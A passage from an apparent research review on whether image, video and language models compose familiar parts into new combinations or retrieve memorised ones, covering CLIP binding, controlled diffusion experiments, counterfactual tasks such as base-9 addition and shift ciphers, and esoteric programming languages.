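Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, examined that harder case in CLIP, using simple scenes with two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of a vector for each object. A simple classifier trained on the picture vectors could tell which colour belonged to which shape 96% of the time. The picture vectors therefore contain the pairing of colour and shape, as *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*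 (2025) had also argued, but CLIP encodes it differently for pictures and text, so it is lost when CLIP compares the two.

Uselis and colleagues tested whether CLIP combines colour and shape by a general rule. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a description of its objects, then tested them on combinations of attributes left out of their training. The predicted vectors identified the separate attributes with more than 80% accuracy once the networks had trained on over 30% of the possible objects. For CLIP's picture vectors, they identified the right combinations at most 20% of the time. CLIP seems to encode each combination in its own way, which looks more like memorising pairs than applying a rule. The test is indirect, since it measures how predictable CLIP's vectors are, not how often CLIP makes mistakes on combinations it has never seen. Small models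 of the same type did learn a general rule when the researchers trained them on enough combinations, so the limit does not come from the type of model.

### A dog and a potted plant

In *GENEVAL*, the paper behind the GenEval benchmark, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) describe an apparent case of composition in an image generator. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned pictures, for one showing a dog and a potted plant together and found none. Stable Diffusion, which was trained mainly on LAION data, could still draw the pair.

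The search is weak evidence that the pair was absent. It used CLIP to pick the four best matches for each prompt, and only 22% of the images returned for two-object prompts contained both objects. Many homes have both dogs and potted plants, so LAION-5B very probably includes them together somewhere. Even if it didn't, drawing them side by side requires no particular relation between them, so the kind of patchwork Kamb and Ganguli described might be enough.

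Across the two-object prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew both objects 51% of the time and the larger SDXL 74%, far more often than the search found both. Both models drew a single object correctly 98% of the time, so by the product rule they should draw two correctly about 96% of the time. The shortfall means that putting two objects in one picture was itself difficult in 2023, even when the prompt specified no relation between them. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that some pairs may have been easier because they occur together in training, but they didn't count them. Kamath and colleagues found that the best recent models get nearly all of GenEval's prompts right, so pairs this simple are no longer very informative about those models.

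Later work has begun to count these combinations. Lovering and Pavlick counted triples in LAION's captions, and *DOS* counts pairs, dividing the number of captions that mention both objects by the number that mention at least one. Objects that usually appear against different backgrounds share captions significantly less often than objects with similar backgrounds, and image generators tend to fail on pairs with different backgrounds. *DOS* attributes the failures partly to the training data. But a camel and a submarine would be awkward to draw together even for a model trained on images of the two together, because one belongs in a desert and the other in the sea. With data from the web, it is therefore hard to separate the effect of a pair's rarity from the effect of its clashing settings.

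Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, avoided that problem by building their own training images and controlling how often each concept appeared. They found that unequal frequencies mattered less than the complexity of the scene, and that counting was especially hard to learn from small amounts of data. When a generator fails on a rare combination of several objects, the main cause may therefore be the number of objects rather than the rarity of the combination, and caption counts alone would not reveal this.

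## Models trained on data with deliberate gaps

A researcher who builds the training data can choose which combinations to leave out rather than search for missing ones. They pick a few attributes, list every combination of their values, withhold some, and train a small model from scratch on the rest. Three shapes and four colours make 12 combinations, so the researcher might train a model on nine and test it on the other three. They know the model never saw those three, whereas counts in web-scale data can only suggest that a combination is absent. They can also change how many combinations the model sees, or how often it sees each one, and retrain it to measure the effect. Lake and Baroni used this method when they withheld most uses of "jump" from SCAN, and later studies have applied it to pictures and videos.

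### Small blue triangles

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models to draw a single shape, either a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The models were given three digits instead of a caption, so failures couldn't come from misinterpreted sentences. The training data contained four of the eight possible classes: large red circles and the three classes that differ from them in one attribute. Of the four withheld classes, three differ from the nearest training class in one attribute, while the small blue triangle differs in two.

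The model drew rough shapes and sizes by epoch 4 (an epoch is one full pass through the 5,000 training pictures). Until about epoch 10, it tended to default to red, the colour of most training pictures. Around epoch 20, it began to use blue correctly in withheld classes that differed from a training class by one attribute. Around epoch 40, it suddenly became able to draw small blue triangles.

Okawa and colleagues explain the late success with a product. Suppose a model has probability p of learning each ability in any one training step and never forgets it. After t steps it has learned a particular ability with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t, and all n abilities with probability

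P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.1 and three abilities, the formula gives:

| Training steps | One particular ability | All three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 7% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% |
| 30 | 96% | 88% |

Someone who tested only the full combination would see almost nothing at first and then a rapid rise, although each ability had improved steadily.

The experiment fits this account only in part. The model learned shape and size early, so one slow ability, colour, caused most of the delay. The formula also treats "make it blue" as a single ability that works everywhere once the model has it. If that were so, small blue triangles should have turned blue at the same time as the other withheld blue shapes, but they took about 20 epochs longer. The model seems to have extended blue gradually from familiar shapes to less familiar ones, much as Lake and Baroni's networks extended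 "twice" to "jump".

Which combinations are missing also matters. In another run, the only small shape in the training data was a blue triangle, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on large blue triangles didn't correct the error, and further training on small circles made the model forget things it had learned.

### New combinations and new speeds

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang and colleagues (2024) compared how their models handled new combinations with how they handled values outside the trained range. The models received the opening frames of simulated videos of simple objects in motion and generated the rest.

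A model with 310 million parameters was trained on three million videos to predict the motion of a ball moving at constant speed. Its average velocity error was 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the trained range, close to the 0.010 error that comes from measuring speeds in the videos. Outside that range the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large, and neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it. This is weak evidence about composition, because a speed the model has never seen is a missing part, not a new combination of parts it has seen.

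The test of new combinations used falling and colliding objects, such as balls, bars and jars. Each video contained four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible sets. The models trained on 6, 30 or 60 of these sets, and people judged whether the models' videos of ten other sets looked physically wrong.

| Sets in training | Wrong on trained sets | Wrong on new sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
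| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

With 60 sets, a model about a fifth of the size got 24% of the new sets wrong, so size helped with new combinations. The benefit of variety is harder to isolate because each set came with 100,000 videos, so the model trained on 60 sets had ten times as much data as the one trained on six. The six sets already included every pair of objects, but seeing each pair interact was evidently not enough to predict what four objects would do together.

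Kang and colleagues then looked at how the models fail. One model was trained only on videos of slow and fast balls. When the opening frames showed a ball at medium speed, the generated ball tended to slow down or speed up until it resembled the training videos. When the gap between the trained speeds was smaller, the model handled most of the missing speeds.

Another model was trained on videos of red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 test cases, when the opening frames showed a blue ball or a red square, the model immediately turned the ball into a square or the square into a ball. It seems to have found the training examples with the same colour and taken the shape from them. In similar tests of other pairs of attributes, colour had the strongest influence, followed by size, speed and shape. For example, after training on fast blue balls and slow red ones, the model made slow blue balls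 speed up but never changed their colour. It usually handled new combinations of size and speed well.

The blue ball is an unusually clear case of retrieval because the correct shape was visible in the frames the model had to continue. But everything red in the training set was a ball, so the set contained no evidence that colour and shape can vary separately. The models that learned to draw small blue triangles had seen red circles, red triangles and blue circles, which do provide that evidence. The difference between the two results may therefore come from the training data as much as from the models.

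### Objects seen on top and objects seen underneath

Tests of colour and shape don't cover relations, in which the same object can play different roles. In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models to draw two icons, one above the other, from captions specifying which was on top. They then tested the models on pairs and orders absent from training.

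They described each training set with two measures. Completeness is the share of icons that appear at least once in a given position. Balance measures how evenly each icon's appearances divide between the two positions. If an icon is on top in a fraction q of its pictures, its balance is

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This equals 1 for an icon that is on top half the time, 0.47 for one that is on top nine times in ten, and 0 for one that never changes position.

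The models got all the new pairs right when every icon appeared equally often in both positions, whether there were 30 icons or 90. When some icons never appeared in one of the positions, accuracy on new pairs never reached 100%, and with few icons it levelled off below 50%. The share of all possible pairs in the training set did not reliably predict accuracy, and some sets with more pairs gave much worse results. Uneven use of icon names as subject and object in the captions slowed learning but had less effect on final accuracy.

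Lovering and Pavlick found that pictures were worse when the requested subject often appeared elsewhere in web captions as an object, but something else about those words could have been responsible. Chang and colleagues varied the roles directly, so their results give causal evidence for a similar effect. An icon that appears only underneath in the training data is like a horse that appears only being ridden.

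Photographs were harder. From 308 pictures of 15 objects placed side by side, the researchers drew training sets that varied in completeness and in balance between left and right. Accuracy on new pairs ranged from 10% to 49%. It was highest with the fully complete and balanced set and lowest with a set in which every object appeared on both sides but unevenly, so completeness alone was a poor predictor of accuracy. In a breakdown of the generated pictures, 41.9% had the right objects in the wrong order, the most common error, and only 13.8% were correct.

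The design of the network also mattered. The first experiments failed until Chang and colleagues added explicit information about where each part of the picture lies, which most open-source diffusion code leaves out. They also found that a simple classifier could identify a noun's role from the output of the text network T5, but not from CLIP's. A model can therefore fail on relations even with well-balanced data.

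### How many combinations are enough

If a model needed examples of most combinations, composition would save little data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) studied this with networks that name two attributes of a picture, such as colour and shape. The study varied the number of values per attribute and the number of combinations in which each value appeared. Accuracy on new combinations improved with more values and more combinations, but not with more pictures of the same combinations.

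They also proved that two combinations per value can be enough if the network represents a picture by adding a vector for each attribute. Suppose it has seen a red circle, a red square and a blue square. It can then work out the missing vector:

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square.

Adding the vectors for "blue square" and "red circle", then subtracting the vector for "red square", cancels "red" and "square" and leaves "blue" plus "circle". With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 combinations could be enough to derive the rest, provided shared colours and shapes link them all together. In the experiment with red balls and blue squares, each colour and shape appears in only one combination, so this subtraction is impossible.

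In the experiments, networks represented pictures in this additive way only when the training data were highly varied. CLIP and DINO (a network trained on pictures without captions) were better than chance at naming attributes in new combinations but far from perfect, which suggests that they have only part of this structure. Even these results are somewhat inflated, because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to choose the best version of each model.

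Work on robots also suggests that partial coverage can be enough. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), success levelled off at about 8 training tasks out of a possible 16 for one kind of task and about 16 out of 64 for another. Covering pairs of instructions helped beyond the effect of adding more tasks. With the falling objects, by contrast, most new videos still came out wrong after training on six sets that covered every pair. This may be because a robot can often carry out one step and then the next, whereas four colliding objects affect one another at once.

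In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of variety and quantity in the training data of image generators. Models that saw many combinations a few times each did better on new combinations than models that saw few combinations many times. Models still struggled with values outside the trained range. One trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with radii up to 24 pixels well, but failed from 27 onwards. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures made no clear difference to these failures.

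The same study gives a reason to distrust results from a single trained model. The researchers trained ten models to draw arrows at given angles, using the same data and design but different random starting points. Four drew the arrow accurately at every angle outside the trained range, while three were off by more than 30° on average near the angle farthest from that range. A single run could therefore have suggested either that such models learn to draw arrows at untrained angles or that they don't.

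Larger models, then, can make better use of varied data, as with the falling objects, but they still need variety. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about small transformers trained on linked facts, where the amount of data needed depended mainly on the structure of the task and little on model size.

### A patchwork of memory

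These experiments show which new combinations a model can produce, but they don't show how it produces them. The theory of Kamb and Ganguli does so for convolutional diffusion models, where each patch of a noisy picture moves towards similar patches from the training images. The weight of a training patch φ in this process is proportional to

exp(−‖x − aφ‖² / 2(1 − a²)),

where x is the noisy patch and a rises from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. The pixel at the centre of x moves towards a weighted average of the pixels at the centres of the training patches.

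The weights are nearly equal at first, but by the end a single training patch determines each pixel. For example, if the squared distances from x to two training patches are 1.0 and 1.2, the nearer patch has only about 1.1 times the weight of the other when 1 − a² is close to 1. When 1 − a² has fallen to 0.01, it has about 22,000 times the weight.

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A model that compared whole pictures could produce only those two, but one that compares patches of three by three pixels can produce any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Horizontal bands two pixels thick meet this condition, and a picture 32 pixels high has room for 16 of them. Since each band can be black or white, bands alone allow 2¹⁶, or 65,536, pictures, all but two of which are new.

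In real networks, the patches start large and shrink to less than about five pixels across, so the model sets the broad layout before the details. The extra limbs come from the late stages, when distant parts of the picture can no longer influence each other. Networks with attention often seem to produce a more coherent object from a similar patchwork.

This makes it hard to distinguish sharply between composition and retrieval. Every pixel in the banded pictures comes from a stored image, yet the model has parts (the patches) and a way of joining them (neighbouring patches must match). It composes patches but not objects, because nothing in the process represents an arm or a leg. The peacock eating rice is similar on a larger scale, since the pecking may come almost unchanged from pictures of chickens.

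A more useful question is therefore which units a model reuses and whether they match those in the request. The video model that turned blue balls into squares had stored "blue square" as something close to one unit. Both it and Okawa and colleagues' model may have memorised their training data, but by the end of training the latter could vary colour and shape separately, as the test required.

Memorisation can help with composition. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) describes a task in which networks saw three images, each with a hidden value from 0 to 9, and had to give the sum. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once in training. The test combined two of those characters, which had never appeared together in training. One network processed the three images separately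 and added the results. Its test loss, a measure of error, was 0.18 when it had memorised the training data and 2.87 when strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevented memorisation.

A network that hasn't memorised the value of a rare character can make little use of a rule for adding. But memorisation alone wasn't enough. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer also fitted the training data almost perfectly, yet its test loss was about 23. The successful network's design already included much of the right way to combine parts, so the experiment shows that memorisation can supply the parts, but not that it teaches a model to combine them. The strong penalty may also have harmed learning in other ways. Zhou and colleagues add that memorisation can hurt when a rare example is mislabelled or has a misleading association.

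### From small models to large ones

Small, ordinary diffusion networks drew combinations that were certainly absent from their training data, so the basic design doesn't rule out composition. The experiments also show that changes in the training data can cause failures, and they suggest what to measure in larger datasets, such as how many different partners an object has and whether it appears in both roles of a relation.

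Failures in small models are harder to generalize to large ones. The model trained only on red balls and blue squares had no other examples of colour or shape, while a large image model is trained on millions of pictures in which both vary. Even if one combination is missing from its data, many similar ones are present. Large models also learn from captions that are often vague or incomplete, while small models usually receive exact labels. Okawa and colleagues compare their method to research on mice and warn against applying its results directly to large models. When they repeated their experiment with photographs of faces, the order in which combinations appeared held only partly, and they attribute one exception to an imbalance between men and women in the data.

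Large models make some of the same errors. Sethi and colleagues tested eight existing text-to-image models on similar tasks. None followed the requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time. *Principia* (2026) gives examples in which video generators made blocks move implausibly after a collision, although in one video a solid cylinder correctly rolled faster than a hollow one. But similar errors can have different causes. For instance, a size in pixels is easy to give a small model as a number but hard to convey in a written prompt.

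Researchers can also train a large model further on data with deliberate gaps, as Fu and Liu did with language models. This is closer to ordinary use, but researchers can be sure of the gap only in the new data, because the original training data may have included the missing combinations. Fu and Liu's results also suggest that models sometimes fail on a withheld combination because they rank a wrong answer above a right one they can already produce. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the models' first answers. When the models could make many attempts, those with only ordinary fine-tuning found a correct answer about as often as those trained with reinforcement learning.

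## Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Researchers outside a company like OpenAI can't remove a combination from its models' training data, but they can take a task that the data certainly contain, such as addition, and make a counterfactual variant by changing one rule, such as the number base. If a model has learned a general way to add that lets the base change, it should do about as well in an unusual base as in base 10. If it has learned patterns tied to base 10, its accuracy should fall and its answers should tend towards the base-10 results.

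*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of this type, covers 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, logic, chess and music. Wu, Qiu and colleagues describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the particular problem and w is the set of background rules. An ordinary test changes only x, while theirs changes w. They don't claim that the variants are missing from the training data. Base 9 is an old idea and some chess players swap the starting positions of their pieces, so these requests are rare rather than strictly absent.

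### Adding in base 9

Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. In 27 + 46, the right column is 7 + 6, which is thirteen, or one nine and four, so that column gives 4 and carries 1. The left column is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 74. A model that reverts to base 10 gives 73. A sum without a carry, such as 23 + 14, has the same answer in both bases, so a correct answer doesn't show which base the model used.

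A model might also fail because it has misunderstood the instruction about the base. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question to each task to check that the model had understood the changed rule. For arithmetic, they asked for the number after a given one (in base 9, 20 comes after 18). GPT-4 got 90% of these right.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on three of the tasks, with and without a request to reason step by step.

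| Task and changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Usual rule, chain of thought | Changed rule, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 100.0% | 23.4% | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Is this chess opening legal? Knights and bishops swapped | 73.8% | 50.0% | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with the rule for numbers inverted | 100.0% | 21.0% | 100.0% | 61.0% |

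Misunderstanding the changed rule explains little of the drop in accuracy. If GPT-4 misread the base one time in ten, its accuracy would fall by about ten points, but it fell by about 60. In chess, GPT-4 always identified where the swapped pieces started, yet it judged the openings barely better than chance.

Chain of thought helped a great deal with SET and only somewhat with base 9. In base 8 it cut GPT-4's accuracy from 82.3% to 60.2%. Worked examples helped more, and 16 of them raised accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. Sixteen two-digit sums contain at most 32 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, so the examples could not have supplied the whole addition table. GPT-4 must already have had much of what it needed to add in base 9 but failed to use it when the prompt only stated the rule.

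Results for longer sums are harder to interpret. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation. But there are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, too many to memorise as whole sums. GPT-4 more likely had a procedure for adding that carries at ten.

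A high score on a changed task can also mislead. In the logic task, Wu and colleagues made the premises absurd by replacing words, such as "dogs" with "headphones". GPT-4 still got 82.7% right with chain of thought, compared with 98.8% on the originals. They point out that a model could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and solve the familiar problem instead.

### Common and rare ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Embers of Autoregression* by asking how training a model to predict the next word should affect it. They expected accuracy to depend on how common the task is and how probable the right answer is as text, even when a fixed rule determines the answer.

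The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. All 25 possible shifts follow the same rule, but some are more common online than others. Forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and tutorials often start with 1. The prompt always named the shift and gave one decoded example.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences whose letters were shifted by 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with every other shift. A model with a general rule for shifting letters would not succeed at shifts of 1 and 3 but fail at 2.

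With a shift of 13, GPT-4 also decoded more of the likely sentences (51%) than the unlikely ones (13%). When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of an ordinary sentence to a similar but odd one, GPT-4 often restored the ordinary word, so a bridge "of their owl" became a bridge "of their own". With a shift of 10, which it could barely decode, it sometimes produced famous lines such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. These are unusually clear cases of retrieval, because the answer depends more on familiar text than on the cipher.

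The researchers also tested GPT-4 on the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) and on a similar formula with no special use (multiply by 7/5 and add 31). It got 33% of the problems right with the first formula and none with the second. In the published example of a failure, GPT-4 answered 457.6 for an input of 328. The right answer was 490.2, and the Fahrenheit formula would have given 622.4, so GPT-4 seems to have attempted the new formula and got the arithmetic wrong, rather than reverting to the familiar one.

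In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" occurs about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order", and GPT-4 scored 80% on sorting in alphabetical order and 32% on sorting in reverse. Sorting numbers provides a useful control, because ascending and descending order occur about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, so reversing an order is not hard in itself.

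### The same tasks on a reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show ...* and found that most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. When asked to join the second letters of a list of words, GPT-4 had been right 3% of the time, compared with 76% for first letters. The o1 preview scored 99.9% on second letters and 100% on first letters.

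Scores that close to the maximum can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. o1 sorted lists into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order when every word began with "i". It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 when the hidden messages were less likely sentences. The probability of the answer still had a large effect. Accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

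The default also affected how much o1 reasoned. It used far more tokens to join second letters than to join first letters, even though it was almost always right on both, so a test that records only accuracy would miss the difference.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Base-9 arithmetic and shift ciphers test whether a model can apply a rule it has been given, whereas a letter-string analogy requires the model to find the rule. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should become *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved problems like this about as well as people.

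Two pairs of critics, Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, replied that the models might only be repeating patterns from the ordinary alphabet. They tested this by scrambling the alphabet. One scrambled alphabet begins *x y l k w b f z t n j*. In that order, if *x y l k* becomes *x y l w*, then *b f z t* should become *b f z n*. A model that falls back on the ordinary alphabet answers *b f z u*.

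*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did much worse with Lewis and Mitchell's scrambled alphabets than with the ordinary one, while people did about as well with both. A fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), varied the number of letters out of place from two to 20. It also checked comprehension, an idea borrowed from Wu and colleagues, by asking which letter comes next in the new alphabet.

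In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled problems require a model to count positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. They gave the problems to about 200 people, to GPT-4, and to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. People clearly outperformed plain GPT-4. The version with code did about as well as people, and without being told to, it used the code only to look up where letters stood in the list.

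Some of the improvement from adding code may have come from extra reasoning rather than the ability to count. Plain GPT-4 was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out a chain of thought as well. The version with code also attempted only 120 problems, so a modest difference between its performance and people's could have gone undetected.

Even so, the reply suggests that GPT-4 could probably see the analogy. Once it knew the order of the letters, it could find the relation between two strings and apply it to a third, but it had trouble working with an unfamiliar order. In the ordinary alphabet it doesn't need to count, because it has memorised which letter follows which. The critics were therefore right that its earlier success depended on familiar material, but that material was the order of the letters and not necessarily the whole answer.

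GPT-4 similarly struggles with one part of decoding shift ciphers, which is shifting the letters. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had it decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. Its accuracy averaged 32% across the 25 shifts. When they replaced the letters with numbers but otherwise kept the task the same, its accuracy was nearly perfect.

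### How far the gap has closed

More recent models can follow many changed rules when the prompt states them. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) created *MatheMagic*, a benchmark that generates new problems for each test by altering simple sums in nine ways. The changes include adding a constant to every result, swapping the meanings of + and ×, and writing the result in a different base. When the prompt stated the rule but gave no examples, GPT-5 got 83.7% right and Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model, got 81.7%.

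Finding the rule from examples was harder for most models. With 512 examples and no stated rule, Qwen2.5 72B reached 51.3%, while GPT-5 reached 87.7%. Some answers marked wrong were reasonable, because many rules can fit a single example. GPT-5's score with one example rose by 59 points when the researchers also accepted answers based on a different rule that fitted the example.

Qwen2.5 72B still got only 43.6% of the changed-base problems right, even with the base stated and 512 examples. This task requires converting a result from base 10, so it isn't quite the same as adding in base 9.

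In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models on arithmetic in base 7. They gave the models sums and products of numbers with up to ten digits, explained the carrying rule, and allowed 32 attempts at each problem. The models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest of the four tasks, and on average 40% of those problems were still unsolved after 32 attempts.

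That contrast changes both the base and the operation, so it exaggerates the effect of the base. The models also probably ran out of tokens on many of the longer base-7 products, since they averaged 7,391 tokens per multiplication attempt and had to stop at 10,240. The smallest model got only 8% of three-digit base-7 sums right on its first attempt, but it solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts. If it had an independent 8% chance on every attempt, it would solve 93% of them at least once, so it could add in base 7, but unreliably.

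Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well have narrowed the gap further. A rare rule no longer made the tested models fail almost completely, as GPT-4 had on most ciphers, but it still made long problems harder.

### Which errors point to retrieval

People also do worse in base 9, at least when they are in a hurry. They have practised base 10 since childhood, and many would convert the numbers to base 10, add them and convert back. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could do the changed tasks well with enough time, but they didn't test this. They also note that a base-9 sum may be harder in itself, because the answers tend to have more digits. A drop in accuracy could therefore reflect lack of practice or extra work, so it doesn't by itself show retrieval.

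Comparing two equally simple changes removes some of that ambiguity. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4 had to place objects on a map after the directions had changed. With chain of thought, it got 71% right when north and south changed places and 23% when east and west did. Some graphics software measures height downwards, so the north-south swap is probably more common in training data.

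The wrong answers can be more revealing still, if the problem keeps different mistakes apart. In 27 + 46, the default answer of 73 is only one away from the correct 74, so a careless slip could produce it too. The same difficulty arises when a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs. A sum with two carries works better. In base 9, 57 + 68 is 136, and the likely mistakes all look different:

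| Answer | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| 125 | The model added in base 10 throughout |
| 126 or 135 | It carried at nine in one column and at ten in the other |
| 114 | It converted the numbers to base 10, added them correctly and never converted back |

Many answers of 125 would suggest that the model was defaulting to base 10. Answers of 126 or 135 would suggest that it was applying the new rule but sometimes reverting to the old one, and 114 would show that it understood the new base but did not convert the sum back into it. Scattered errors would point to weak arithmetic.

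O'Brien and colleagues sorted errors in roughly this way, separating ordinary base-10 answers from failed attempts at the new rule. As Qwen2.5 72B saw more examples, it gave fewer ordinary answers and made more new mistakes. It had begun to follow the changed rules without yet mastering them, which a single accuracy score would not show. Counting only successes can also mislead. Under a rule that rotates the digits of each number, ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer 65% of the time, so a model that ignored the rule would look fairly competent.

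They also tested whether a symbol's old meaning interferes with learning a new one. In one version, + might stand for multiplication. In another, a meaningless letter replaced the operator. After 64 examples, Qwen2.5 14B got 35.5% right with the familiar symbols and 99.1% with the letters. The model could easily learn a new symbol for an operation, so most of the difficulty came from overriding what + already meant. Alam found the same pattern when nonsense words replaced "winner" and "loser" in board games.

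For ciphers, Prabhakar and colleagues worked out what different ways of solving the task should look like. A model that follows the rule but makes occasional mistakes should do worse as the number of steps grows. It can count backwards or forwards, so a shift of n takes min(n, 26 − n) steps per letter. If each step goes wrong with probability e, a simple version of the prediction for a seven-letter word is

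accuracy = (1 − e)^(7 × min(n, 26 − n)).

With e at 1%, accuracy would be 93% for a shift of 1 or 25, 43% for a shift of 12 and 40% for a shift of 13, the hardest. GPT-4's accuracy fell towards the middle shifts and recovered near 25, as this account predicts. But it jumped at 13, the most common shift online, which the number of steps alone can't explain. Accuracy also depended heavily on how likely the decoded word was.

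The letters that GPT-4 wrote out before its answer help to separate these influences. When the hidden word was a common one, GPT-4 often got some of these letters wrong but still gave the right word at the end, much as a reader might correct STAZ to STAY. This happened in 34 of 100 cases with a shift of 4 and in 55 with a shift of 13. When the hidden word was a nonsense string, it happened once with a shift of 4 and 19 times with a shift of 13. GPT-4 couldn't have recognised a nonsense string as a familiar word, so it probably had a second way to decode the letters that worked only for a shift of 13. This could be a memorised table of letter pairs, which can decode words the model has never seen but doesn't work for a shift of 12.

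## Programs in languages that are hardly ever used

Base-9 sums and shift ciphers change one rule of a familiar task. Programming allows a larger change, because a tester can set the same problem in Python, which models handle well, and in a language that hardly anyone uses. The obvious candidates are esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes, challenges or art rather than for practical work.

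The best known is Brainfuck, which Urban Müller created in 1993 as an attempt at the smallest possible compiler. A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. There are eight commands, each a single character. This program uses six of them to add the number in the second cell to the number in the first:

`>[-<+>]<`

| Symbol | What happens |
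|---|---|
| `>` | The pointer moves from the first cell to the second |
| `[` | A loop begins, unless the second cell holds 0 |
| `-` | The second cell goes down by one |
| `<` | The pointer moves to the first cell |
| `+` | The first cell goes up by one |
| `>` | The pointer returns to the second cell |
| `]` | The loop repeats until the second cell holds 0 |
| `<` | The pointer finishes on the first cell |

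If the cells start with 3 and 2, they hold 4 and 1 after one pass through the loop and 5 and 0 after two.

The other two commands read and print one character at a time, which makes input harder than addition. The digit 5 arrives as its character code, 53, and 999 arrives as three characters. A cell can't hold a number above 255, so 999 + 1 needs a cell for each digit and a way of carrying between them, whereas Python can handle the input, addition and output in one short line.

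### Eighty problems in five languages

*Let's Take Esoteric Programming Languages Seriously*, a 2025 essay, reports that ChatGPT's programs in esoteric languages generally contained basic syntax errors, although its explanations of them were plausible. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, made the comparison systematic. They wrote 80 problems, 20 in each of four tiers: Easy (e.g. add two integers), Medium (compute a factorial), Hard (count the primes up to N) and Extra-Hard (find the longest increasing subsequence of a list). A program counts as a solution only if it passes all six tests for its problem.

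The five languages can all express any computation Python can, so every problem has a solution in each. The repository counts in the table come from GitHub's topic tags and are only a rough proxy for what models saw in training. Companies also have little commercial reason to train models specifically on these languages.

| Language | What a program looks like | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
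| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands acting on a row of cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, followed in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | A play whose characters hold numbers | 11 | 2.5% |

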